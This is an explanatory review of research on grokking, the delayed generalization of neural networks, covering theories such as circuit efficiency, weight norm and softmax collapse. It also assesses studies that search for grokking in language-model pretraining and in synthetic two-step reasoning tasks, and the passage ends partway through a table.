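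Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, an effect they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the pairs left out fell close to zero. The change was sharp and came at almost the same size whatever the strength of weight decay, as their theory requires. A slow search for the right rule would not by itself explain why a network loses the rule after finding it.

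The team also looked for semi-grokking, in which accuracy rises late but stops partway because the two circuits are so evenly matched. It trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or about 12 to 16% of the table. At least six clearly ended in this state, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. This supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory would also have held if one circuit had dominated completely in every network.

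One earlier result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53, the networks never generalized at the usual weight decay but grokked when it was five times as strong. If the claim is right, the weaker setting should eventually have worked too. It may have needed more epochs than the team allowed.

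Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete. It relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their well-known division run, and it doesn't explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn. It also requires that no circuits fall between memorization and the full rule. Varma and colleagues expect a realistic task such as language modelling to involve many circuits, including ones for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. These partial solutions would make the jump in test accuracy more gradual.

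### The size of the starting weights

Another explanation is that a network groks because its weight norm, the total size of its weights, is too large at the start of training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each fixed norm, and the corresponding test loss. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, starting high and then falling to near zero and staying there. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm. A network that starts far above this norm can quickly find a nearby solution that fits the training data, but it generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk its weights.

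This account also gives a formula for the delay. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force left after the network fits its training data, the norm shrinks roughly as w₀e^(−γt) from its starting value w₀. It reaches the good value w_c after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ,

so halving the weight decay should double the wait. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate another with random weights, using 100 examples and twice the standard starting weights. The time needed to fit the training examples did not depend on weight decay, while the time needed to generalize was inversely proportional to it. Without weight decay, the network never generalized. Networks that started with half the standard weights always generalized quickly.

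The same reasoning suggested how to produce grokking on ordinary data. Networks normally generalize without delay on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training images. They also trained an LSTM on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size. It fitted the reviews within about 100 steps but did not begin to generalize until around step 1,000, and the improvement was less abrupt than in arithmetic. With standard starting weights, it generalized early. A network that predicts a property of molecules showed a late drop in test loss when it had only 200 examples and starting weights three times the usual size.

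These experiments show that grokking can occur outside arithmetic, but only under unusual conditions. Liu and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary data as relatively weak. They note that standard methods of setting the starting weights usually keep the norm at or below the good value, which would explain why engineers seldom see grokking.

With arithmetic tables, however, networks grok even from standard starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. The rest of an addition network has to distinguish about p² cases if the embedding arranges the numbers randomly, but only about p if it arranges them in a useful order. For p = 113, that is more than 12,000 cases instead of 113. Memorizing the larger number of cases takes larger weights, so the weight norm grows while the network overfits and falls once the representation improves. When the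 team kept the norm small throughout training, the delay before generalization almost disappeared.

The representation also affects how visible the jump in accuracy is. On MNIST, a network with a poor representation still reaches about 95% accuracy and one with a good representation close to 100%, which leaves little room for late improvement. In modular arithmetic, a network with a poor representation performs at chance, so there is much more room for accuracy to rise.

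### From fixed features to learned ones

Another explanation is that the rule comes late because the network starts learning new features late. At the start of training, a network can sometimes fit its examples with very small changes to its weights. Its internal features then stay almost as random as they began, and training mainly changes how the network combines them. Theorists call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. Feature learning begins when the weights have moved far enough to create new features, such as the circles in the addition network.

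In work first released in 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues described grokking as the transition from lazy training to feature learning. Song and Ye (2026) explain in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* that, on this account, the delay before generalization depends on the scale of the network's outputs, the amount of data, and how well the initial features suit the task. Poorly suited features may be enough to memorize the training set but not to generalize.

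Modular addition is a clear example of such a mismatch. Because the numbers are arbitrary symbols, random features can tell whether two problems share a number but not whether two numbers are close together. Knowing that 3 + 5 = 8 doesn't help with 3 + 9 unless the network has learned how 5 and 9 are related. *Why Do You Grok?*, by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, proves a version of this for networks whose training would go the same way if someone relabelled the numbers. In the kernel regime, such a network needs to train on at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs to achieve a small error on modular addition. The paper also proves that certain networks with one hidden layer can generalize from far fewer pairs if they fit the training data while keeping their weights small.

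This account is compatible with circuit efficiency, because it explains a delay that Varma and colleagues assumed. It can also explain the effect of large starting weights, which make it easier for a network to fit its examples without changing its features much.

### Grokking without weight decay

Other parts of training, such as dropout, can take the place of weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' network grokked with dropout in all three runs at each of two settings, but never with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The researchers suspect that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier circuit does, whereas the absolute-size penalty concentrates it in a few.

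Some optimizers also produce repeated bursts of instability late in training, called slingshots. These often accompany grokking in runs without weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues suspect they favour simpler solutions. But many of their own one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so a network trained with weight decay doesn't need them to grok.

#### When rounding stops the learning

Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, drew attention to the softmax, the calculation that turns scores into probabilities. If the right answer leads its only competitor by z, its probability is

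1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Without weight decay, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the lead of the right answer's score over the others. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the lead exceeds about 17, the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, and the example no longer pushes the right answer's score up. If this happens across the training set, the network can stop learning before it finds the rule. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they replaced the softmax with a function that avoids the rounding problem, networks grokked without weight decay.

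Nanda and colleagues had already found that when they calculated the loss at lower numerical precision, many of its gradients rounded to zero and slingshots appeared in a one-layer network. Some failures to grok may therefore result from computer arithmetic rather than from the task or the network's design.

#### A delay with no circuit to learn

Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found delayed generalization in a model too simple to learn new features. The model separates two classes of points with a flat boundary, w · x + b = 0, where w is a list of weights and b is a number called the bias. It was trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the delay did not require large starting weights. In the case they studied, the best boundary passes through the origin, so the ideal bias is zero.

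Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary have most of the influence. If more of them belong to one class than to the other, they push the bias away from zero, which can lower test accuracy while every training example remains correctly classified. The bias then settles near a fixed value, but the weights keep growing in proportion to log t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, so it shrinks as 1 / log t. Halving the distance reached at step 1,000 takes until about step 1,000,000, because log t doubles only when t is squared.

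This model's test accuracy can recover long after the model has fitted the training data, even though it never replaces a memorizing circuit with a general one. Vedantam and colleagues also saw the bias behave as predicted in a deeper network trained on MNIST. A late rise in test accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that a network went through the three phases found in the addition network.

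### Model size and the size of the table

Song and Ye found in May 2026 that the likelihood of grokking does not simply rise with a network's size, even though larger networks can memorize more. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime p, with ten random starts for each combination of size and prime. They counted a model size as consistently grokking only if all ten runs generalized later than they memorized.

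Song and Ye compared how long each model took to generalize with how long it took to memorize. The generalization time was the number of epochs the model needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. To measure memorization time, they gave the model random answers containing as much information as the training half of the division table and recorded how long it took to fit them. Grokking should begin at model sizes where memorizing becomes faster than generalizing.

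A model's ability to memorize its training data was not enough to make it grok. For p = 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits if treated as random. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured, a model with about 55,000 parameters could store them all. Yet some models with more than enough capacity generalized without delay, because they learned the rule before they could memorize the answers. As models grew, the memorization time at first fell faster than the generalization time, and consistent grokking began near the size at which the two were equal. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, grokking typically began at a size about a third smaller than predicted, although the predicted sizes put the primes in almost exactly the right order.

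The range of model sizes that grok consistently narrows as p grows. A larger table takes longer to memorize, while the rule takes slightly fewer epochs to learn. Song and Ye fitted formulas to the smaller primes and predicted that no model size would grok consistently above about p = 168, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 193. When they tested larger primes, a few model sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did so at 193, 197 or 199. Individual runs at those primes may still have shown a delay.

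The same trend appears in the one-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues. Networks trained on 30% of the table grokked at p = 113 (about 3,800 pairs) but generalized immediately at p = 401 (about 48,000 pairs). At p = 401, networks trained on 5 or 10% of the table never generalized, while those trained on 20% generalized immediately.

Besides model size, a network's embedding can affect whether it memorizes or generalizes first. Song and Ye cite a demonstration by Pearce and colleagues in which a network generalized immediately because its embedding already placed the numbers on a circle. This supports the idea that networks spend much of the delay building that representation. Song and Ye's predictions need recalibrating for each training set-up, and their results on starting weights and depth were inconclusive. They would like to extend the method to more natural tasks, but would first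 have to define what counts as generalizing there.

### What remains unexplained

One of the five researchers who wrote the modular-addition paper later admitted in an online discussion to not knowing the real explanation for grokking. The researcher called the paper's account of why general solutions have smaller weights hand-wavy, and said that one reason the team had given, that weight decay favours more distributed solutions, was somewhat false. The researcher added that the team had paid too little attention to how the optimizer behaves.

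The same researcher questioned part of the evidence in *Omnigrok*. The Adam optimizer changes weights by steps of roughly constant size, so each step matters less when the weights are large. Keeping the weight norm high therefore has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which could explain some of the harm that Liu and colleagues attributed to large weights. The researcher had also considered whether grokking happens because embeddings learn too slowly with standard starting weights, but this did not fit the addition network, where the weights that contribute to the answer quickly reached similar sizes.

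Even the circuit was not fully explained. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2024) still described the compact explanation of MLP layers as an open problem, and used the modular-addition networks as a first case study. In a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that first presented the work, Nanda thought that people took too much interest in the Fourier algorithm and in grokking itself. Nanda's co-author went further and asked whether any of the grokking results mattered. The co-author observed that good work on a toy model often leaves many small confusions, and that it is hard to know which are important.

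### The conditions for grokking

Repeated data may be the most important condition for grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, drawing new random numbers at every step so that it almost never saw the same problem twice. Its training and test losses fell together, and it did not grok. Its loss still dropped abruptly several times, as it learned to predict different digits of the answer. When the team used the same 700 problems throughout training, a wide gap opened between the two losses before the test loss fell. A network can learn a skill suddenly without grokking, and the delay in test performance appears only when the network can first memorize its examples.

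The share of the table used for training matters too, as Power and colleagues had found. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 113, networks trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs grokked, those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately, and those trained on 20% or less had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

Ordinary language-model pretraining differs from the toy experiments on each of the main conditions.

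| Condition that favours grokking | In the toy experiments | In ordinary language-model pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated data | The network trains on the same few thousand examples for thousands of epochs | The model sees most text about once, so it has little chance to memorize a passage before meeting new ones |
| One task | A single rule solves everything, and partial solutions help little | The model learns many skills at different speeds, and partial rules already improve its predictions |
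| A limited sample of a finite table | The sample is small enough to memorize but large enough to make the rule more efficient | The text is not a sample of one finite table, and there is usually far too much of it to memorize in full |
| Strong regularization | Strong weight decay continues long after the network has fitted its training data | Weight decay is common but usually weaker (often 0.1, against 1 in the modular-addition network), and the model never fits all its training text |
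| Large starting weights | Researchers enlarge the weights to produce grokking on images, reviews and molecules | Developers normally choose starting weights that keep training stable, without enlarging them in this way |

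## The search for grokking in language-model pretraining

In a toy network, researchers measure the delay in grokking as the number of steps between training accuracy reaching a chosen level and held-out accuracy reaching the same level. This measure does not work in single-pass pretraining, because each batch of text is new to the model. The loss on that batch is already a test result, so the two steps coincide apart from noise. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) mentions an earlier argument that grokking should not occur when data are unlimited. Consistent with this argument, the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on fresh addition problems did not grok.

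Although a document may appear only once in the corpus, a short string such as "7 + 5 = 12" appears many times. A model could in principle memorize the common sums during a single pass and learn to add later. A corpus has no ready-made training and test sets for addition or grammar, so researchers looking for this effect have to decide what counts as having fitted the training data and what counts as generalizing.

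Three papers make this choice differently. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's overall training loss with its ability to copy random strings. *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the conference version of their 2025 paper, compares the loss on groups of training passages with results on benchmark questions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) compares grammar questions whose wording occurs in the corpus with those whose wording does not.

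| Ability tested | Model size | Sign that the model has fitted its training data | Sign that it generalizes | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying random strings | 162 million parameters | The training loss levels off | Copying accuracy surges | About 10 billion tokens |
| Mathematics benchmark | 7 billion | The loss on a group of training passages becomes low and steady | A group of related questions becomes consistently right | 120,000 to 485,000 steps |
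| Grammar | 60 million (also 35 and 130 million) | Accuracy reaches 80% on items whose key phrase occurs in the corpus | Accuracy reaches 80% on items whose key phrase does not | 0 to 900 steps |

### Local grokking in OLMoE

OLMoE is an open mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, from throughout pretraining. Li and colleagues used ten of these, evenly spaced from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000. They studied mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry, with 10,000 training passages and 10,000 test items for each.

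A passage counts as memorized from step t* if its average loss per token, ℓ, meets two conditions at every checkpoint from then on:

ℓ_t ≤ ε and |ℓ_t − ℓ_T| ≤ δ,

where T is the last checkpoint. The first condition requires a low loss and the second a steady one. Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each subject, so that 20 to 25% of the passages qualified before the end of training.

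A model fresh from pretraining follows instructions poorly, so the researchers tuned each checkpoint on questions and answers for three epochs before testing it. This tuning trained only a small set of added weights. To limit contamination, they removed the 10% of test items most likely to have appeared in the model's training data. They counted an item as learned from the first checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, with at most one later error.

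Li and colleagues then grouped the passages by the step at which the model memorized them, and the test items by the step at which the model learned them. An algorithm paired the passage groups one to one with the test-item groups, making the texts in each pair as similar in meaning as possible. The published example shows four pairs from mathematics.

| Passages memorized at step | Matching questions learned at step | Delay in steps |
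|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

Li and colleagues call this local grokking, because each group of data has its own timing. They contrast it with the global grokking seen in toy networks, which memorize most of the training data together and later improve on most test items together. They write that global grokking "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". This negative result is more reliable than the local one, since it comes from the overall curves and doesn't depend on how the data is sorted or paired.

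### What the sorting does to the curves

"Memorized" has a much weaker meaning here than in the toy experiments. In a check on the chemistry passages, Li and colleagues tried values of ε between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 1.5 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−1.5), or 22%, and a loss of 2.0 means 14%. The toy networks gave their training answers probabilities close to 100%. The first checkpoint, at step 5,000, is also less than half a percent of the way to the last one. If the text arrived in random order, the model had not yet read most of the passages that count as memorized at that step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have described a low loss on unread text as generalization.

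The sharp rise in each group of questions is a product of the sorting. If a model learns to answer 100 new questions between each checkpoint and the next and never forgets any, its overall accuracy rises in a straight line. But if a researcher sorts the questions by the checkpoint at which the model learned them, every group jumps to 100% at a single checkpoint. The rule for passages similarly guarantees a flat loss curve after t*. The analysis leaves out questions that the model never learns for good. The remaining evidence is that the model learns the passages before the questions.

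Even the order is partly a result of selection, because Li and colleagues concentrated on passages memorized early, which leave more checkpoints in which to watch what follows. If there were one group of questions for each of the ten checkpoints, and groups were paired at random with the passages memorized at the first four, all four groups of questions would come later than their passages in about 26% of pairings. In only 2.5% of pairings would the delays also never shrink from one pair to the next, as in the table. The growing delays are therefore harder to explain by chance than the delays themselves, though the evidence for them is four pairs from one subject out of four. Li and colleagues take them as a sign that harder material takes longer both to memorize and to generalize from. Difficulty could also put the groups in the same order without any link between memorizing and generalizing,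 because easy passages probably resemble easy questions and a model will master both early.

The length of the delay also depends on the threshold ε. Li and colleagues found that varying ε shifted the point at which passages count as memorized. They treat this shift as harmless, and it is harmless for their claims about routing. But a stricter threshold shortens the delay, because passages count as memorized later.

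Muckatira and colleagues raise two further objections. First, Li and colleagues define grokking by the training loss alone, without a validation set to show how the model does on unseen examples of the same kind. Second, they tune each checkpoint before testing it, so it is unclear whether the dynamics come from pretraining. A later checkpoint might know no more mathematics than an earlier one but benefit more from the same three epochs of tuning. Li and colleagues report two results that partly answer the second objection. Doubling the size of the added weights made little difference on commonsense questions, and a second, much smaller model showed similar patterns without any tuning. But both results concern routing, and neither repeats the measurement of the delay.

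### Changes in routing

Because the model was a mixture of experts, Li and colleagues could check whether anything changed inside it after the loss had settled. For each input, they listed the experts that together carried 70% of the routing weight in each layer. They called this list the input's pathway, and measured how many insertions, deletions and substitutions it takes to turn one pathway into another.

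Pathways were nearly identical at the start of pretraining, diverged as the model memorized individual passages, and then became more alike among related passages. After memorization, the early layers changed most, while pathways in the last layer diverged further. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift from processing each passage separately to sharing computation across passages, which would resemble the toy network's shift from memorized answers to a general circuit.

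The distance between the pathways for mathematics and code passages rose and fell without a trend, so the convergence was confined to related texts. This is evidence against another explanation the team considered, that pathways converged because developers push the router during training to use all the experts about equally, which could alter every pathway at once. How evenly the model used its experts also explained only about 6% of the variation in pathway distance. Pathways also converged after memorization in nanoMoE, a 55-million-parameter model that the team trained on about 25 billion tokens.

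The link to test accuracy is less secure. Across the four subjects, the correlation with accuracy was −0.93 to −0.98 for pathway distance and −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss. These figures use only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, and the reported rank correlations suggest there were just four to six of them. Two quantities that each drift steadily in one direction will correlate strongly over so few points, even if they are unrelated. Pathway distance also changed little, staying between roughly 525 and 555 when averaged over all subjects.

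Li and colleagues' second measure tracks how smoothly an input's routing passes from layer to layer. They describe it as rising when routing becomes more consistent, but the formula as printed gives a higher number for more erratic routing. Either the formula or the plotted quantity seems to have the wrong sign.

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that ties simpler routing to better generalization. It applies to a one-layer model whose router never changes and whose experts stay close to their starting weights. Training that stays this close to the starting weights is called lazy, and Kumar and colleagues argue that a network must leave this stage to grok. So the theorem can explain why some routing patterns generalize better than others, but it doesn't describe a network that changes from one pattern to another.

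None of this is a mechanistic counterpart of toy grokking. In the modular-addition network, researchers could remove the general circuit and measure how much the model still relied on memorized answers. Nobody has separated two such circuits in OLMoE, or altered its pathways during pretraining to see whether the model then fails the matching questions. Li and colleagues cite work on two other mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3-MoE, in which encouraging similar routing for related inputs improved results. That work took place after pretraining, so it supports the idea that shared pathways are useful but doesn't show that they form late.

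### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues wanted a split closer to the original one, with familiar and unfamiliar examples of a single task. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

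From each pair the team extracted the shortest stretch of words that contains both the error and the context needed to spot it, here "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counted as exposed if either version appeared word for word in the training text. All other pairs were unexposed and served as a validation set. The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The team trained the 60-million-parameter model three times from different random starts and measured how much later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy than the exposed pairs.

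To check whether the group sizes alone could explain the lag, the team reshuffled the pairs 1,000 times into random groups of the same sizes. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a lag at least as long as the real one, after adding one to both the number of such shuffles and the total, so the smallest possible value is about 0.001.

| Grammar test | Exposed and unexposed pairs | Lag in steps (three runs) | p-value (three runs) |
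|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, 1 | 873 and 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 0.001, 0.003, 0.087 |
| Determiner and noun, 2 | 883 and 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.682, 0.911, 0.706 |
| Subject and verb, 1 | 383 and 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 |
| Subject and verb, 2 | 476 and 524 | 300, 900, not reached | 0.001, 0.001, none |
| Irregular past participles | 234 and 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 |
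| Sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat existing" | 254 and 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 0.024, 0.030, 0.002 |

Muckatira and colleagues selected these six tests from BLiMP's 67. They dropped 19 that the models learned almost at once and 27 on which the models never reached 80%, then others that had no suitable short phrase, too few exposed pairs, or unexposed pairs that never reached 80%. They point out that none of these filters favours tests in which the exposed pairs are learned first. However, their last step does favour such tests, because they left the second determiner test out of their main analysis for showing no lag, though they report the result. They therefore found a lag in five of six tests, from a part of the benchmark chosen because its learning was visible within 2,000 steps.

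The shuffling shows that exposed and unexposed pairs differ in something that affects when the model learns them, but it can't show that the difference is exposure. A phrase that turns up in 200 million tokens will tend to consist of common words, and the model has many other sentences from which to learn that "students" is plural. It would probably master pairs with common words sooner even if the exact phrases were missing from the corpus. In that case the model would be learning the same rule for both groups, one word at a time, and the lag would reflect differences in word frequency.

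Muckatira and colleagues come closest to addressing this problem when they discuss a 2026 study by Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, which found that word popularity has only a small effect on grammar tasks in fully trained models. They consider this consistent with their own finding that the gap narrows during training. But the effect could be small at the end of training and still have been large in the first 2,000 steps. Comparing groups matched for word frequency, or repeating the training without the exposed phrases, would distinguish between the two explanations.

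The definition of exposure adds to the doubt. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if it first appears long after the model has learned to answer correctly. An occurrence of the incorrect version also counts. "Student perform" is wrong as a sentence but normal in "help the student perform", and memorizing it would, if anything, push the model towards the wrong answer.

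The models were also far from fitting their training data. Their training loss fell steeply while the lag appeared and disappeared, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. In a toy network, the delay begins after the training loss has almost reached zero. Muckatira and colleagues call their lag an analogue and contrast it with the prolonged gap of many-epoch training.

A hard threshold can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. To guard against this, they recorded how much higher the model's log-probability was for the correct sentence than for the incorrect one. For the first subject-and-verb test, this margin rose from about 0 at step 100 to 0.6 at step 400, 1.9 at step 600 and 2.6 at step 2,000. The improvement is real, and on this scale it looks more like steady learning than a sudden change.

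During training, attention shifted towards the word that determines whether the sentence is grammatical. Given "Raymond is selling this sketch", one head in an early layer moved much of its attention at "sketch" from "Raymond" to "this". The biggest shifts occurred in a few heads, and most of these heads differed between tests. But the comparison starts at step 100, when the model has learned almost nothing, so nearly any component would look different a few hundred steps later. The team did not switch these heads off to see whether accuracy on the unexposed pairs fell.

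The lag also appeared in the 35- and 130-million-parameter models, although the 35-million one usually reached 80% on unexposed pairs first. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force a small model to find general patterns earlier. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the others, which would slow it down regardless of its capacity.

### Copying that arrives late

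Lv and colleagues trained a 12-layer model of 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. At intervals during training, they tested its ability to copy by showing it 50 strings of random tokens in a row and then repeating the first twelve tokens of one string. The model was correct if it continued with the six tokens that had followed those twelve. The training loss had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy was still low at 10 billion and rose sharply at 15 billion.

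A levelled-off training loss is very different from a memorized training set. In a single pass through the data, the loss on unseen text levels off at the same time as the training loss, so there is no gap between the two to close later. The overall loss also averages over every kind of prediction, and copying accounts for only part of it. The published paper includes a reply to this point, evidently because reviewers pressed it. Lv and colleagues used a score from earlier work on copying, which measures how much the earlier part of a text helps the model predict the later part. The score settled after about 4,000 steps, or 1.85 billion tokens, and they infer that the model could by then copy within its training data.

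This is the best available evidence that the ability came in two stages, but the two measurements use different tasks. In ordinary text, the model can predict a repeated name from many clues besides the exact tokens before it, whereas in random strings those tokens are the only clue, and the training data contain little like such strings. The later surge may therefore reflect the model learning to copy from the preceding tokens alone, which would barely change its score on ordinary text.

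The scoring also makes the surge look steeper. All six tokens have to be right, so a modest, gradual gain in per-token accuracy produces a sharp rise in the score. A model that copies each token with probability 0.7 scores about 12%. At 0.9 it scores 53%, and at 0.98 it scores 89%.

Lv and colleagues also varied the batch size. All the models began to copy after about 38,000 updates, even though the one with the largest batch had by then read four times as much text as the one with the smallest. They compare this to a 2024 finding by Wang and colleagues that the amount of data does not affect the speed of grokking. Power and colleagues did find that less data meant a longer wait, but their result depended on the share of a finite task that the network had seen, and a web corpus has no such share. The batch-size result fits a simpler explanation, that the model needs a certain number of weight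 changes to build the attention heads it uses to copy. Copying also began earlier with a higher learning rate, as this explanation would predict.

Lv and colleagues tested the toy explanation most directly by adding regularization. Dropout in the attention layers moved the surge from 15 billion to 10 billion tokens, though it also made the curve bumpier. Weight decay of 0.1 raised the final accuracy, but they report an earlier surge only for dropout. In toy networks, weight decay usually controls how long the delay lasts, so these results are at best partial support for a shared cause.

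### Larger models and predictions made in advance

OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters, is the largest model in which anyone has reported grokking during pretraining, and it is far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026. No direct replication of the three studies, successful or failed, seems to have appeared. One obstacle is that OLMoE is, according to Li and colleagues, the only large mixture-of-experts language model with a full public set of pretraining checkpoints. Their routing measures do not yet work on dense models, which have no experts to choose between. Copying would be easier to follow up, because *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) already includes six models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

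Some researchers would not expect a larger search to find much. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) cites an argument by Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) that grokking and other puzzling effects in deep learning may appear only in very specific situations, which limits their practical importance. The pretraining evidence so far is consistent with this argument. It includes several kinds of delay, but no case in which a model memorized a set of examples and later replaced the memorized answers with a rule. People who prefer to start from frontier models would have predicted roughly this result. The evidence does not settle whether grokking returns when training data repeat, as those who take their questions from large models predict.

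A convincing positive result would probably have to be a forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs is retrospective, as it was for the progress measures in modular addition. Li and colleagues present their routing measures as a way to monitor generalization during training with very little extra computation. But they count a passage as memorized only if its loss stays close to ℓ_T, which nobody knows until the run is over.

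## Grokking when training data are repeated

Training runs that repeat their data resemble the toy experiments more than single-pass pretraining does. Researchers have taught models small sets of facts over hundreds of passes, and reinforcement learning often reuses the same few hundred problems. Pretraining may also repeat more data if developers run short of new text. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described grokking as occurring almost exclusively in closed domains, where a fixed set of rules generates all the examples.

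### Two-step questions about invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case outside arithmetic in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained a transformer on basic facts, of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on some of the conclusions that follow, such as the birth year of Barack's wife. The actual data were random symbols, with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. The model had to give each conclusion without writing down the intermediate step. It had eight layers and roughly 57 million parameters outside the embedding, over a hundred times as many as the first network that grokked. Weight decay was 0.1, the usual value for language models.

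The model fitted more than 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the held-out two-step questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. At the team's batch size, the model needed about 23 passes through the data to fit it and more than 1,100 to generalize.

The length of the delay depended on the ratio of inferred to basic facts in the training data. The run just described had a ratio of 7.2. At a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7% of the held-out questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay. When the team added entities but kept the ratio fixed, the delay stayed about the same, measured in passes through the training data. Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters rather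 than its size, and offered this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In this set-up, each basic fact can combine with about 19 others, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38% of all possible conclusions and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio leaves that share unchanged, and the share also controls the delay in arithmetic tables. With more entities, the general solution also requires the model to store more basic facts, so the critical size should grow with the task.

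Wang and colleagues explain the result through circuit efficiency. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorizes everything has to store 40,000 basic facts and about 274,000 conclusions. A model that reasons in two steps needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 80,000 entries. As expected, stronger weight decay shortened the delay.

They also used activation patching to look for the two steps inside the network. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact and find the linking entity (Michelle, in the example), and the upper layers use it to look up the second fact. The linking entity was already present in the middle of the network before the delay began, but it had little influence on the answer. That influence grew steadily while the model was still failing held-out questions, much as the addition circuit grew before accuracy jumped. This is good evidence that the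 explanation of grokking extends beyond modular arithmetic, but it does not show that grokking occurs in language models, because this network is still a toy trained only on synthetic facts.

#### Facts the model has never had to combine

The team kept 5% of the basic facts out of every two-step example. The model learned these facts individually but never combined them, even after 2 million training steps. It failed because its circuit can use a fact in the second step only if the upper layers hold a copy of that fact, and storing a copy there does not lower the training loss if the fact never serves as a second step.

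The results were different for comparison, where the model learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to say which of two entities was older. After a similar delay, it could also compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. In this task, the model looks up both facts at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each. When the team made the layers share weights, composition of unfamiliar facts improved too, as the explanation predicts.

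### Adding synthetic facts to real questions

Ordinary text rarely states so many conclusions. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of questions based on Wikipedia, the ratio of inferred facts to basic ones is about 0.5. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, used a language model to write additional facts and questions until the ratio reached 8 for comparison questions and 6.25 for composition questions. They aimed to exceed 3.6, which they take from Wang and colleagues as the minimum for slow grokking.

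Most of the data was now synthetic. For the comparison task, the team expanded 120 basic facts about places in five countries to 1,000, and 60 inferred facts to 8,000, so about 98% of the facts were synthetic. The model was also small. The paper calls it GPT-2 Small and gives its size as 124 million parameters, but describes eight layers, whereas GPT-2 Small has twelve. The team trained it from scratch for up to 300,000 steps with a weight decay of 1, and reported the best of three runs.

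| Training data | Comparison, unfamiliar facts | Composition, familiar facts | Composition, unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | not reported | 3% |
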